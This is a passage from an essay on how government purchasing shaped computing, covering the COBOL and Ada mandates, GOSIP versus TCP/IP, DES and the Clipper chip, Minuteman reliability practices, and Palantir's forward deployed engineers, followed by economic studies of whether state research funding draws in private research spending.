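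### Did open terms cause anything themselves?

The American military was open mainly when openness was useful to it. It required second sources to protect its weapons programmes from delays. It spread information about computers because it thought it needed a large industry to supply them. ARPA similarly supported general research in networking because it reasoned that a computer industry able to meet military needs would also require civilian customers.

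TCP/IP suited the military as well. In 2003 the computer scientist David Reed was asked why a defence project had given up some survivability to connect existing networks. He replied that a network connected to nothing else is of little use, however tough it is, and wrote in *Survivability* that connecting networks was the military's bigger problem. Cerf often wrote about the internet's value to the armed forces, and BBN went on to build networks for military intelligence agencies. The NSA imposed secrecy when it needed it.

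Perhaps, then, the terms only reflected what the buyer needed. A military that needed many suppliers and compatible equipment would have encouraged an open industry even under different terms. A buyer who copied its contracts without sharing its needs might not get the same result.

Europe provides the best evidence against this. Its defence ministries also needed reliable parts and computers, yet they relied on established suppliers and shared less. The need for reliable parts did not force a government to choose second sources, so that choice could have had effects of its own. Even if a need leads a buyer to adopt certain terms, those terms may be how the benefits reach other firms. The Air Force was worried about delays, for example, but the exchange it required gave Texas Instruments' competitors a way to learn the company's manufacturing methods.

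Another possible source of the internet's openness is the people who built it. Abbate finds that academic scientists dominated the group that built ARPA's networks and brought their habits of collegiality and open exchange to the design. The Requests for Comments began with a graduate student rather than a contract requirement. ARPA's contribution may have been to hire people who already shared their work and let them continue. The same contract with a more secretive supplier might have produced a much more closed network.

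## Does steering work when the state is a small buyer?

By 1978 the government's share of American integrated circuit sales had fallen to 10 percent. Military parts often performed worse than civilian ones, though they could survive more heat and vibration. In 1980 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to close the gap. It planned to spend a little over $200 million over six years, but spent nearly $900 million over ten and still missed its goals. Mowery takes this as a sign of how little influence the government had once civilian customers dominated the market.

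If he is right, a state customer can steer a technology only while it buys a large part of the output. The government has also tried to steer programming languages, network protocols, ciphers and operating systems, often as a fairly small buyer, and two of those attempts clearly worked.

### COBOL spread quickly

In the late 1950s, a program written for one manufacturer's computer usually wouldn't run on another's. A 1959 survey found that the average data processing installation had spent $800,000 on programming and would have to spend another $600,000 to move its programs to new hardware. Computer users and manufacturers asked the Defense Department to sponsor a common language for business. The department had the same problem, with 225 computers, another 175 on order, and more than $200 million invested in programs. The Department of Defense's *COBOL Initial specifications for a Common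 Business Oriented Language* came out in April 1960.

The department's buying rule, which dates from about the same time, pressured computer manufacturers to provide COBOL compilers, the programs that translate COBOL into a computer's own instructions. A manufacturer without one risked losing the sale of the whole machine, which would cost it much more than writing a compiler.

IBM had designed its own rival to COBOL, COMTRAN, and thought it better. Burt Grad, who joined IBM's programming group in February 1960, recalled that pressure, particularly from the Defense Department, led the company to drop COMTRAN and support only COBOL. He also had the impression that other manufacturers didn't want IBM to own the language of business computing, though he knew about the COBOL committee's debates only from colleagues. IBM announced the change in late 1962, and by 1970 COBOL was the most widely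 used programming language in the world.

Mowery thinks the Defense Department's share of the custom software market helped COBOL spread, but he gives no figure for that share and says no reliable series of the department's software spending exists. The share of computers is easier to estimate. By 1966 the whole federal government had at most 10 percent of the computers installed in the United States. The Defense Department's share of new orders in 1960 may have been higher, since its outstanding orders would increase its own stock by 78 percent. But the military was clearly not the manufacturers' only customer, so that can't be why they adopted COBOL.

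Businesses would probably have adopted a common language without the rule. FORTRAN, IBM's language for scientific work, had no such rule supporting it. Yet *Programming Languages and Standardization in Command and Control*, a RAND study for the Air Force (Haverty and Patrick, 1963), described it as the most prevalent language in use on many types of computer. IBM had also planned to let other manufacturers use COMTRAN. The Pentagon therefore had more effect on which language businesses used, and on who controlled it, than on whether they shared one.

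### Ada struggled even inside the Pentagon

By the early 1970s the Defense Department's programmers were using at least 450 languages and dialects, according to a widely cited estimate in the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997). Good programming tools for so many languages would have cost too much, and in many cases only the original contractor could maintain a system. The department decided to create one language for embedded software, which runs inside equipment such as missiles and aircraft. It released Ada in 1980, required it for new mission-critical software in 1983, and extended the requirement to most of its other software in 1987.

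Ada's supporters hoped that civilian companies would also adopt it, so that the military could use their software, but few did. By the mid-1990s Ada accounted for about 2 percent of American computer applications. In the programming job ads that the Council's committee reviewed in two newspapers, fewer than 3 percent of the references to languages and tools were to Ada. C and C++, which had no mandate, each had more than 23 percent.

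Mowery cites the contrast between Ada and COBOL as further evidence for his view. The Pentagon's spending on software rose more than thirtyfold in real terms between 1964 and 1990, or about 14 percent a year. The military was therefore a far bigger software customer for a company considering an Ada product in the 1980s than it had been for the COBOL suppliers, but the company could also earn far more by writing other software.

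The state's small share of the market does not explain well what happened inside the Defense Department, where there were no civilian buyers to outnumber it. In 1994 Ada made up 33 percent of the mission-critical code written in general-purpose languages. Another 22 percent was in C, which had never been on the department's approved list. Projects needed a waiver to use another language. The department approved most requests, yet it had granted only 31 waivers since 1992. The Council concluded that many projects had simply ignored or manipulated the rule. Other managers used Ada where it made little sense because they feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them.

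Ada also had practical problems. The first compilers arrived years late and were slow, unreliable and expensive. C compilers were easier to write and usually appeared first for a new microprocessor. Export controls had restricted Ada technology, and only 6 of the 53 top-ranked American graduate programmes in computer science offered courses in it. The lack of teaching may have mattered less than it seems, because COBOL was never popular in universities either, while Pascal was popular there for years without catching on in industry.

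Ada did best where few commercial products met the military's needs, as in weapons software. Some civilian developers also chose it for aircraft, medical instruments and industrial control, where a software failure can kill people. The Council judged that the mandate had helped with specialised military software but was often counterproductive elsewhere, because it kept the department from using commercial tools written for other languages.

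Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary in charge of the policy, ended the Ada mandate on 29 April 1997. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Paige (1997) told programme managers to consider Ada alongside other languages and to stop asking for waivers. An executive at Rational Software, which sold Ada tools, told Keller that the change might even help Ada, since many engineers disliked the language because it was compulsory.

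The Council had also recommended spending $15 million a year to keep Ada current. Hamilton and Pape (2017), in *Ada*, call the Council's case for continued support compelling, though Hamilton ran the Pentagon's Ada office at the time and had an obvious interest in that support. The Pentagon instead decided to close the office (Route Fifty, *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office*, 1998). Ada's later history therefore can't show how the language would have done with funding but no mandate.

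### Agencies bought OSI and used TCP/IP

In the 1980s many governments expected Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of international network protocols, to replace TCP/IP. In September 1986 the National Bureau of Standards began meeting with other federal agencies to choose the OSI protocols the U.S. government would buy. They called the result the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP.

The Defense Department had paid for TCP/IP, but it supported the move to OSI. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* describes the department as a major contributor to GOSIP. In July 1987 Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense, wrote that OSI would become the department's only mandatory protocol family two years after GOSIP became a federal standard. According to *GOSIP Overview*, agencies had to specify GOSIP from August 1990 whenever they bought new networking products or made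 major upgrades.

There were few finished OSI products to buy. In 1987 even the Corporation for Open Systems, which existed to test such products, chose TCP/IP for an internal network because its supplier, Sun Microsystems, didn't yet support OSI.

The mandate also applied to what agencies bought, not what they used. An agency could order OSI software to satisfy the rule and run TCP/IP on the same computers. Tech Monitor reported that, according to observers, most of the OSI technology bought under the rule was never unwrapped. That account is second-hand and may be exaggerated. NIST, the Bureau's successor, described both protocol families as widely used when it announced a panel to review the policy. But *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (Bradner, 1994) says TCP/IP kept spreading while GOSIP was in force, though Bradner was not neutral because he helped lead the group that sets TCP/IP's standards.

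In May 1994 the panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs, and NIST soon proposed making GOSIP optional. In *Proposed NIST changes to FIPS 146 and 179*, Medin (1994) urged other network engineers to write in support, predicting that "special interests" would object. NIST later confirmed the end of the mandate.

No reliable figure exists for the federal share of the networking market at the time. Australia, Canada, Japan, Sweden, Britain and West Germany had issued profiles like GOSIP, but even with the support of several government customers, OSI did not displace TCP/IP.

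### The government set one cipher and failed to set another

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect unclassified government data that companies could also use. IBM submitted one, the NSA evaluated it, and in 1977 the Bureau made it the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Agencies that encrypted unclassified data generally had to use DES, but it was optional for companies.

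The NSA influenced the length of the DES key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. According to a declassified history of the agency, the NSA wanted 48 bits, IBM's design had 64, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying them all took 1/256 of the work that IBM's original length would have required. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

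Later evidence suggests that the S-boxes, the tables DES uses to replace one group of bits with another, were designed to strengthen it, although critics had also suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness in them. Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack that traces how small differences between messages change the encrypted results. DES resisted it unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's team, disclosed that the team had known of the method by 1974, designed the tables to resist it, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. A Senate committee had found in 1978 that the NSA persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and indirectly assisted with the tables, but did not tamper with the design.

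Banks adopted DES to protect cash machines and money transfers. It suited them because it was public, IBM licensed its patents without royalties, and no other published cipher had been scrutinized as closely. The government didn't have to buy much encryption equipment to get this result, because its influence came from the Bureau's authority to set a standard and the NSA's knowledge of how to break ciphers.

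Neither had as much influence on university researchers, who had begun to publish work on cryptography. In 1978 the government placed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, but withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with researchers. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them, a precedent for the agency's 2026 requests to AI labs. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, but public cryptography continued to grow. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, and the activist John Gilmore put a copy on the internet.

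In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a classified NSA cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Officials persuaded AT&T to use Clipper in a secure telephone that it had planned to build around DES. The Justice Department ordered several thousand of the phones, but hardly any private customers bought them.

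As with the integrated circuit, the government was almost the only early buyer of Clipper. But the chip's main new feature helped the police and disadvantaged the person buying the telephone. Anyone who wanted private email could already use PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released for free in 1991.

The feature also had a technical flaw. Each chip sent a block of data that let investigators recover the call's key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could generate random blocks until a false one passed the check. One in 65,536 would pass, and his equipment took about 42 minutes on average to find one. That was too slow for a telephone call but fast enough for a stored message. Clipper was already selling poorly by then, so the flaw probably didn't cause it to fail.

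### The Orange Book and secure operating systems

The Defense Department published its criteria for secure computers, the Orange Book, in 1983. An NSA centre used them to rate operating systems on a scale from D, the lowest, to A1. A system rated C2 made each user log in individually, controlled who could open which files and kept a record of what people did. A system rated B1 or higher also had to attach secrecy labels to data and enforce them even against a file's owner. A 1987 federal policy called for C2 protection on many shared government computers by 1992.

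Several commercial systems earned a C2 rating, though few went much higher. Companies had good reasons to want separate logins and an audit record, but they had much less use for labels designed to keep top secret files from people with a lower clearance. The Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a system designed for an A1 rating, then cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few customers.

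Evaluations could take years and applied only to a particular version and set-up, so a product might be out of date by the time it had a rating. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned its C2 rating in 1995 for a computer without a network connection, when businesses were connecting nearly all their computers to networks. Many agencies also kept buying unrated systems, which gave suppliers little reason to pay for an evaluation.

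### How the attempts compare

| Attempt | Year | What the state required | State share of the market, or best proxy | Rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL | About 1960 | COBOL support on general-purpose computers for the military | At most 10% of installed computers in 1966 | COMTRAN | Most widely used language by 1970 |
| DES | 1977 | DES for agencies encrypting unclassified data | No figure; banks were important private users | Companies' own ciphers | Standard cipher in banking |
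| Review of cryptography papers | 1981 | Nothing; review was voluntary | Not a market | Ordinary publication | Little effect |
| Ada | 1983 and 1987 | Ada for most new military software | No figure; share falling by the early 1990s | C and C++ | About 2% of US applications |
| Orange Book | 1983; C2 goal for 1992 | Rated security features | No figure; large only for systems with secrecy labels | Unrated systems | C2 features spread; higher ratings stayed rare |
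| GOSIP | 1990 | OSI in new network purchases | No figure | TCP/IP | Mandate dropped after 1994 review |
| Clipper | 1993 | Nothing; the state placed orders and held the keys | Nearly all Clipper telephones | DES and PGP | Few private sales |

We cannot calculate how closely success followed the state's share of purchases without the missing figures. Seven well-known cases would be too few anyway, especially because several explanations usually fit each one.

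### When a small share is enough

A supplier's incentives suggest when the share should matter. Suppose a company sells the same product to everyone and will lose all its government customers if it ignores a requirement. Let P be its total profit, s the state share of that profit, F the cost of meeting the requirement, and d the fraction of its civilian business it would lose because civilians dislike the change. Meeting the requirement pays if

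sP > F + d(1 − s)P

If the change costs almost nothing, this simplifies to d < s/(1 − s). A company that gets 10 percent of its profit from the state will accept the requirement only if it expects to lose less than about 11 percent of its civilian business. At 50 percent or more, it will accept even if every civilian customer leaves.

A small buyer can get what it wants when its requirement is cheap to meet and private customers don't mind it. COBOL support cost little next to the price of a computer, and many businesses wanted it anyway. DES also made a product more attractive to banks. Clipper, by contrast, gave private customers a reason to buy something else, and an A1 operating system cost a great deal to develop. Companies can sometimes avoid choosing between the state and private customers by making a separate government version. The state then gets what it wants without steering the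 civilian product.

The calculation assumes that the state will stop buying. That threat seems to have been credible enough with COBOL to influence IBM. Ada and GOSIP were weaker tests of a mandate's power, because so many government staff found ways around the requirements.

### Timing and free versions

In 1963, Haverty and Patrick concluded that it was too early for the Air Force to choose a standard programming language. They held that the industry first needed more basic standards, such as common formats for magnetic tape, along with mature technology and extensive experience among users.

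COBOL met none of these conditions in 1960. A Navy evaluation two years later found compilers that translated only 3 to 11 statements a minute, so a 1,000-statement program took between an hour and a half and five and a half hours to compile. Ada's designers had much more experience to draw on. COBOL's success suggests that a mandate benefits more from coming before users have invested in a rival than from coming when the technology is ready. DES also came before users had invested in a rival, but GOSIP took effect more than seven years after the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP.

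In most of the cases, price also fits how widely the technology spread. Computer manufacturers in the 1960s usually included software in the price of the machine, so customers didn't pay separately for a COBOL compiler. Universities could get TCP/IP almost free with Berkeley's Unix, but early Ada compilers were expensive. A free one, GNAT, arrived only in the 1990s. The number of institutions teaching Ada rose 47 percent in less than three years around that time, though the Pentagon was also giving grants for Ada teaching.

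Free software was not enough to get most programmers to use OSI applications. By the late 1980s they could get ISODE, a free package that ran these applications over TCP/IP networks, but most still used TCP/IP's own. Clipper could not have had a free software version, because its cipher was secret and existed only inside a chip.

The government's share of the market alone fits Ada's failure outside the military and the shortage of highly rated operating systems fairly well. It does not explain why banks adopted DES, or why COBOL spread when the government owned so few of the country's computers. It explains GOSIP's failure least well, because federal agencies could have adopted GOSIP regardless of what private companies did. The agencies already had working TCP/IP networks, and they could buy OSI products without using them.

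## Did state customers change how firms worked?

The idea of imprinting comes from a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued that organisations keep features of the period in which they began. Industries that arose at the same time often still employed a similar mix of workers generations later. According to *Social Structure & Organizations*, a summary of the essay by Talking About Organizations, the early forms often survived attempts to change them.

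### What would count as an imprint

A practice shows a state customer's imprint on a firm only if it began with that customer and continued after the state's share of the firm's revenue fell. A firm that tests every part because its current missile contract requires it is only following instructions.

Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an old practice might survive: it still works better than the alternatives, tradition and vested interests protect it, or the organisation faces too little competition to need to change. In the first case, the firm might well have adopted the practice without the state.

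Christopher Marquis and Zhi Huang tested imprinting on American banks, which could not expand into other states until deregulation began in 1978. Before then, only some states let banks open branches. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011), the researchers found that pressures at a bank's founding could affect how it handled new challenges even after those pressures were gone. State law makes this a fairly good test because a bank's founders had little control over it. Electronics firms could choose their customers, so a similar comparison among them would be a weaker test.

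They could not choose when those customers left, however. In 1963 the Pentagon cut its purchases of microwave tubes, which Varian Associates made for radar. Military sales were then 65 percent of Varian's business. *Cold War Armory* (Heinrich 2002), a history of military contracting in Silicon Valley, describes how the company lost $1 million in 1964 and hurried into civilian markets. By 1966 the military share of its sales had fallen to 46 percent, and managers expected it to reach 25 percent by 1971. But Varian lost money again in 1971, and new managers gradually raised the military share back to 60 percent.

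Varian seems to have been unable to drop the habits it formed serving its first customer. But Heinrich also blames badly chosen acquisitions for its trouble, and semiconductors were replacing Varian's tubes in many civilian products. Lockheed's satellite business had similar trouble. Its 1975 proposal for a civilian communications satellite got the lowest technical and financial ratings of any bidder, which fits Heinrich's view that builders of spy satellites overdesigned their products. Lockheed later wanted to sell images from space, where its experience was an advantage, but the government refused it a licence.

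### Minuteman's inspectors

Minuteman missiles had to sit underground for years, ready to launch. Because their gyroscopes took hours to warm up, much of the electronics had to run continuously. In late 1959 the guidance contractor, Autonetics, began a programme to make components about 100 times more reliable.

To see why it wanted such a large improvement, suppose a guidance system has 10,000 parts, any one failure stops the system, and each part fails on average once in 10 million hours. The system will then fail about once every 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If each part becomes 100 times more reliable, the system will run for about eleven years between failures.

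Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (2000), which reprints a report from 1960, describes how Autonetics planned to station its own specialists in every component maker's plant to watch how the work was done. Autonetics also gave each part a serial number and kept a record of its manufacture. This practice, called traceability, lets engineers who find one bad part track down others made the same way.

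According to Heinrich, the manufacturing discipline that Fairchild adopted for Minuteman later helped it compete on quality in civilian markets against more established firms such as Texas Instruments. This is the best evidence that Minuteman changed how a commercial company worked.

Fairchild's customers gave its engineers a reason to worry about loose particles that caused a fault in their early transistors, but the engineers tracked down the particles and devised the test for them themselves. Moore (1998), in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology*, says they were concerned because many of the transistors were going into uses that required very high reliability. He recalls that they could cause the fault in almost any of these early transistors by tapping it hard enough with a pencil. They automated the tapping test and cleaned the parts more carefully.

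A later account casts doubt on whether Minuteman changed all of Fairchild. *Strict control kept out semiconductor flaws* (Speer, 1969) quotes Gordon Russell, who managed Fairchild's aerospace and defence marketing, as saying that Apollo had "really taught us a lot about reliability" and that Fairchild had designed traceability procedures for Apollo "that had never been done before". But Autonetics had been keeping manufacturing histories of its parts for most of a decade. Perhaps Russell meant something more thorough, since Fairchild could now trace a batch back to the processing of the silicon. Or perhaps what the people making transistors had learned from Minuteman never reached those making integrated circuits.

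Russell also said that Apollo parts needed separate production lines because workers on an ordinary line could not concentrate well enough to meet the standard. Motorola gave its high-reliability workers special smocks and brought in the astronaut Frank Borman to meet them. These measures were designed to make one group behave differently from the rest of the factory, so they were unlikely to change how everyone else worked.

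Bert Stelzer of Motorola's reliability department told Speer that Apollo had not required any major new manufacturing process. Motorola ran every part for a time before shipping it, to expose early failures, and lost only 1 or 2 percent, many of them borderline rather than broken. NASA was mostly paying for proof that the parts were as good as Motorola already believed.

### The practices outlasted the missile but not the standards

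In *Implosion*, a history of high-reliability electronics, Temple (2013) finds that people still used "Minuteman reliability" to describe individual components well into the 1970s. The Minuteman missile programme's methods also went directly into the rules for making military satellite parts. The methods began with one missile and stayed in use for a long time, but the satellite parts still had a military customer.

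The methods also needed constant attention. Lincoln Laboratory's *Procurement of Reliable Semiconductor Devices for Military Space Applications* examined how to add stricter wire-bond tests to production lines and how to trace each device to its silicon wafer and the machine that bonded it. The laboratory would not have needed to work out how to introduce such checks if Minuteman had made them routine throughout the industry.

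New technology also weakened the link. Univac was a subcontractor on a later Minuteman system, and the main contractor gave it a list of preferred parts that Boeing and Autonetics had used before. According to the VIP Club, a group of Univac retirees and former colleagues in Minnesota, hardly any of the semiconductors on the list were suitable because the design needed more recent ones, so Univac had to apply the same caution to newer parts.

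In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to use commercial specifications wherever they could. Two years later, *The Future of Components for High Reliability Military and Space Applications* (Hanlon, 1996) predicted that military-specification components would disappear by the end of the century. When important satellites began to fail in the early 2000s, reviews pointed to the government's dropping of military standards about a decade earlier, though Temple thinks this was only part of the cause. If suppliers had made the practices their own, dropping the standards should have done less damage.

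Civilian chips provide a harder test. Defence's share of American semiconductor shipments fell from 27.7 percent in 1967 to 11.7 percent in 1977, according to Heinrich. Around 1980, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard shocked its American suppliers by announcing in a speech that Japanese chips had far fewer defects than American ones. The Los Angeles Times (1995) puts the Japanese defect rate at one 27th of the American rate and dates the study to 1979. HP Memory Project's *Thoughts about the Art Fong narrative memoir* dates the speech to 1980.

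American executives accused Japanese firms of screening out defective chips before shipping. The Minuteman and Apollo programs had required much the same of American firms in the 1960s. One buyer's figures can't represent every chip on the market, but they suggest that American firms had not made careful screening routine for ordinary memory chips.

*Manufacturing* (congressional Office of Technology Assessment, 1983) gives another reason to doubt that the military had a lasting influence. Quality and reliability generally improve as a firm gains practice making a product. Motorola's 6800 microprocessor, for example, became much more reliable between 1974 and 1979. A firm could therefore have learned to make reliable chips without a missile contractor's inspectors in its factory. The Office also traces the American habit of separating design, production and quality control to Frederick Taylor's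 early twentieth-century management theories. If that is right, Taylor's theories may have influenced American factories more than the Air Force did.

### IBM kept federal work in its own division

IBM gave its military work a separate organisation in the 1950s, which became the Federal Systems Division in 1959. Its plant in Owego, New York, was the customer for Fairchild's first transistor. IBM needed a silicon device that could switch enough current to drive magnetic core memory. Moore recalls that this was fortunate, because such a device was large enough for Fairchild to make with its new photographic process. Fairchild then sold the transistor for many other uses. A military requirement therefore influenced what an outside supplier learned to make, even though IBM kept its military work separate.

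The division developed its own ways of writing software. Harlan Mills, a mathematician there, promoted the chief programmer team, in which one expert writes the most important code and a small staff supports them. The division tried this from 1969 on a system for searching the *New York Times*'s archive, and Terry Baker, who led the programming, published an account in 1972. This was one of the division's best-known methods, and its showcase was a project for a newspaper, so it is hard to credit the method to a state customer alone.

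Another of the division's groups, in Houston, wrote the flight software for the Space Shuttle. It recorded every error and then looked for the weakness in its procedures that had let the error through. When IBM sold the division to Loral in 1994, it lost the people who knew how to work this way. The group kept up the practice under Loral and then under Lockheed Martin, which took over most of Loral in 1996. But NASA was the customer throughout, so nobody can tell whether the practice would have survived without NASA.

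Many other firms kept defence work separate from their commercial work. Intel released its 8086 microprocessor in June 1978 but took another two years to produce a military version, by which time civilian customers already had its successor, the 8088. In 1980 it licensed an earlier design royalty-free to Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, which made the radiation-resistant version itself. Fairchild's policy of avoiding most federal research money also had a legal advantage, because the government could claim rights to the results of research it funded.

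This separation protected the civilian business from slow approvals, heavy paperwork and a customer who cared less about cost, but the firm also learned less. When Fairchild sold transistors for Apollo to the contractor Raytheon, Raytheon did much of the testing and sent back any batch in which too many failed. Russell disliked the arrangement because Fairchild needed the test results to monitor its own manufacturing.

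Separation can also affect how a company sees itself. In 1991 a spokesperson for the chip maker AMD worried about publicity that might make the company look like a major part of the military-industrial complex. Heinrich points out that AMD was then the Pentagon's fifth-largest direct supplier of integrated circuits. Employees on the civilian side of such a firm may sincerely remember it as having had little to do with the military.

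### From codebreakers to supercomputers

The Navy helped create Engineering Research Associates. At the end of the Second World War, the Navy wanted to keep a team of its codebreakers together, and in 1946 some of them started the company in St Paul, Minnesota. Four years later, the company delivered Atlas to the Navy's codebreakers. It was one of the first American computers to store its program in memory. Remington Rand bought the company in 1952 and later combined it with Univac. William Norris, one of the founders, left in 1957 to start Control Data. The engineer Seymour Cray soon followed him, and in 1972 Cray started his own company.

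Codebreaking agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories wanted the fastest computer they could get. They employed good programmers and were willing to write much of the software themselves, partly because their work was secret. A company with customers like these could put nearly all its effort into hardware. Cray Research sent its first machine to Los Alamos for a trial in 1976 with very little software. Programmers at Livermore wrote an operating system that both laboratories used on their Crays.

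This way of doing business did not last. The National Center for Atmospheric Research, a civilian centre and the first organisation to buy a Cray-1, wanted the company to supply an operating system and a compiler. Car makers and oil companies bought Crays in the 1980s, and few of them wanted to write an operating system. By 1986 Cray was offering its own version of Unix. The emphasis on speed lasted much longer, but Cray's civilian customers were paying for speed too.

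Control Data's demands also reached its suppliers. In the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Oral History Panel* (2007), Ed Pausa, who set up a Fairchild plant in Maine in 1962, remembered Cray among the customers who were "always pushing for the fastest switching speeds". He said the plant had to find unusual ways of testing transistors as a result. If Cray got his priorities from codebreakers, those priorities affected how a factory tested its products even when the state was not the buyer.

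People who leave one company to start another could take its habits with them. The sociologist Damon Phillips describes the theory that companies founded this way are more likely than other new companies to copy an earlier generation, but he cautions that researchers had done little to test it. The Minnesota companies allow a rough comparison. One branch of Engineering Research Associates stayed in defence. *Semiconductor Technology Progression at Univac/Sperry/Unisys/LMCO in Minnesota* (Benson, 2014) follows it through Univac, Sperry and Unisys to Lockheed Martin. Its engineers spent decades checking components. One attended twice-yearly meetings on the subject with other contractors and government agencies, and the VIP Club reports that the company kept sending someone for over 40 years.

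Both branches began with the same codebreakers, but one became known for speed and the other for caution. Their later customers are a likely reason. A laboratory can restart a failed calculation, but a missile that fails is useless however fast its computer is.

### Palantir's engineers at the customer's desk

Autonetics put inspectors in its suppliers' factories, and Palantir sent engineers to work beside its customers. Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others started Palantir, a data analysis company, in 2003 to find terrorists with methods like those that PayPal, Thiel's previous company, had used to find fraud. In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA had set up in 1999, invested early. It put in only about $2 million, but it also gave Palantir access to intelligence analysts. The CIA was Palantir's only customer until 2008.

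Analysts could not send secret files to a start-up or describe their work freely to outsiders, so Palantir's engineers visited them, watched them try the software, changed it and came back. Palantir later called people in this role forward deployed engineers. They write software at the customer's site for that customer's problem, and Palantir builds the most useful parts into its main product.

Palantir kept the practice even after the government's share of its revenue fell sharply. Government customers provided 47 percent of revenue in 2019, according to the prospectus Palantir published the next year, and by then its engineers were also working with companies such as Airbus. This meets the test for an imprint better than any effect Minuteman had on Fairchild. However, the government share rose again to about 55 percent in 2024, so Palantir has never had to manage without government, its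 first kind of customer.

The practice may also have lasted because it worked. Large companies, like spy agencies, have messy data and staff who find it hard to explain what they need. Until 1969, IBM sent systems engineers to help its computer customers at no separate charge, and most of those customers were ordinary businesses. Working with the CIA may explain why Palantir adopted the role so early in its history, but companies can develop a similar role without working with an intelligence agency.

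AI companies adopted the role and Palantir's name for it, "forward deployed engineer". OpenAI set up a team of them in early 2025, and Anthropic was also recruiting them that year. Monthly advertisements for the role on the job site Indeed rose more than 800 percent between January and September 2025, though from a small base. The labs had an obvious commercial reason to send engineers to customers, because many businesses had bought access to AI models and were struggling to connect them to their own data and procedures.

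OpenAI also had a personal connection to Palantir through Bob McGrew, a former Palantir engineering executive who became OpenAI's chief research officer and later gave talks to start-ups about how the role worked. But he left OpenAI in 2024, before it set up the team. Although OpenAI has also placed engineers with the military, neither it nor Anthropic began with a state customer. They copied a practice that had already proved useful, rather than developing it for their own first customers.

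### Did the customer change the firm or choose it?

Suppose 40 of 100 component makers already test every part, and a missile contractor buys only from those 40. All of its suppliers test every part and none of the other firms do, so comparing the two groups would make the contractor look very influential, even though it hasn't changed how any firm works.

Firms also choose their customers. Palantir's founders wanted to work on counter-terrorism before In-Q-Tel invested. Cray might have built the fastest computers he could for any buyer, and the weapons laboratories would pay the most for them. Berlin credits Robert Noyce's hands-off management for much of Fairchild's openness to new ideas, and Noyce would probably have managed the same way at a company with different customers.

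Changes within one firm are better evidence, especially if they closely follow a contract and were recorded at the time. The early evidence from Minuteman is strong by that standard, because Autonetics announced in 1960 what it would require of its suppliers. Engineering Research Associates is even stronger evidence of a customer's effect on a firm, because its founders would probably have gone separate ways without the Navy. Palantir falls in between, because its founders chose the customer, but working with secret data gave them little choice about where their engineers worked.

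Figures for many firms would help separate the two explanations. Ran looked for evidence that electronics firms with defence contracts later did better than comparable firms without them, but found the existing numbers unsatisfactory or missing. Ran proposed compiling new ones from procurement records and company accounts.

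## What statistical studies find about state demand and research

Economists have begun to compile the kind of figures Ran wanted by matching government contracts to companies' research spending, patents and products. But even figures for many firms don't by themselves show whether firms differ because of the contracts or because of how the government chose them. Outside events can also distort the results. If an army starts buying drones in the year that batteries become much lighter, drone makers would probably have spent more on research anyway, and the figures will overstate the army's effect. If a government sends contracts to struggling firms to keep them open, the contracts will look useless even if they help.

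A case history can't solve this problem, because it can't show what Fairchild would have done in 1959 without the Minuteman missile. With data on many firms, a researcher can look for changes in state spending that were unrelated to the firms' own prospects, such as those caused by a foreign threat or a narrow loss in a competition, and then see what the firms did next.

### Does state money draw in private money?

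State money for research could replace private money. A firm might spend it on a project it was going to fund anyway, or take engineers off other work to carry out the contract. Economists call this crowding out, and they call it crowding in when firms respond by spending more of their own money.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked for both effects in industry data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in records of French firms. Because governments may favour industries that are already doing well, they used changes in predicted defence research funding. The prediction roughly assumes that each industry gets its usual share of the national defence research budget. If aerospace usually gets 30 percent and a war adds $1 billion to the budget, its predicted funding rises by $300 million, whether or not aerospace firms have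 promising new ideas.

Moretti and colleagues found that when government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10 percent, privately funded research rose by 5 to 6 percent, an effect known as crowding in. When the working paper came out, ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, reported a lower figure of 4.3 percent for defence research.

The dollar value of these percentages depends on how much research private firms in an industry already fund. If the state funds $100 million of research and firms fund $400 million, 10 percent more state money is $10 million and 5 percent more private money is $20 million. If firms fund only $100 million, the same $10 million from the state draws in $5 million of private money.

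The main difficulty is that a military build-up brings both research funding and weapons orders, so it is hard to tell whether firms that do more research are responding to the funding or to the sales they expect. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, so firms seem to respond even to military budgets that pay them nothing.

Slavtchev and Wiederhold (2016), in *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?*, studied government purchases but not research contracts, so their work more closely tests the government's effect as a customer. In their model, when a government buys more high-tech products without changing its total spending, innovation becomes more profitable across the economy and firms do more research. They tested this on federal purchases in American states from 1999 to 2009, comparing each state with itself over time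 so that lasting differences, such as California's large technology industry, would not affect the results.

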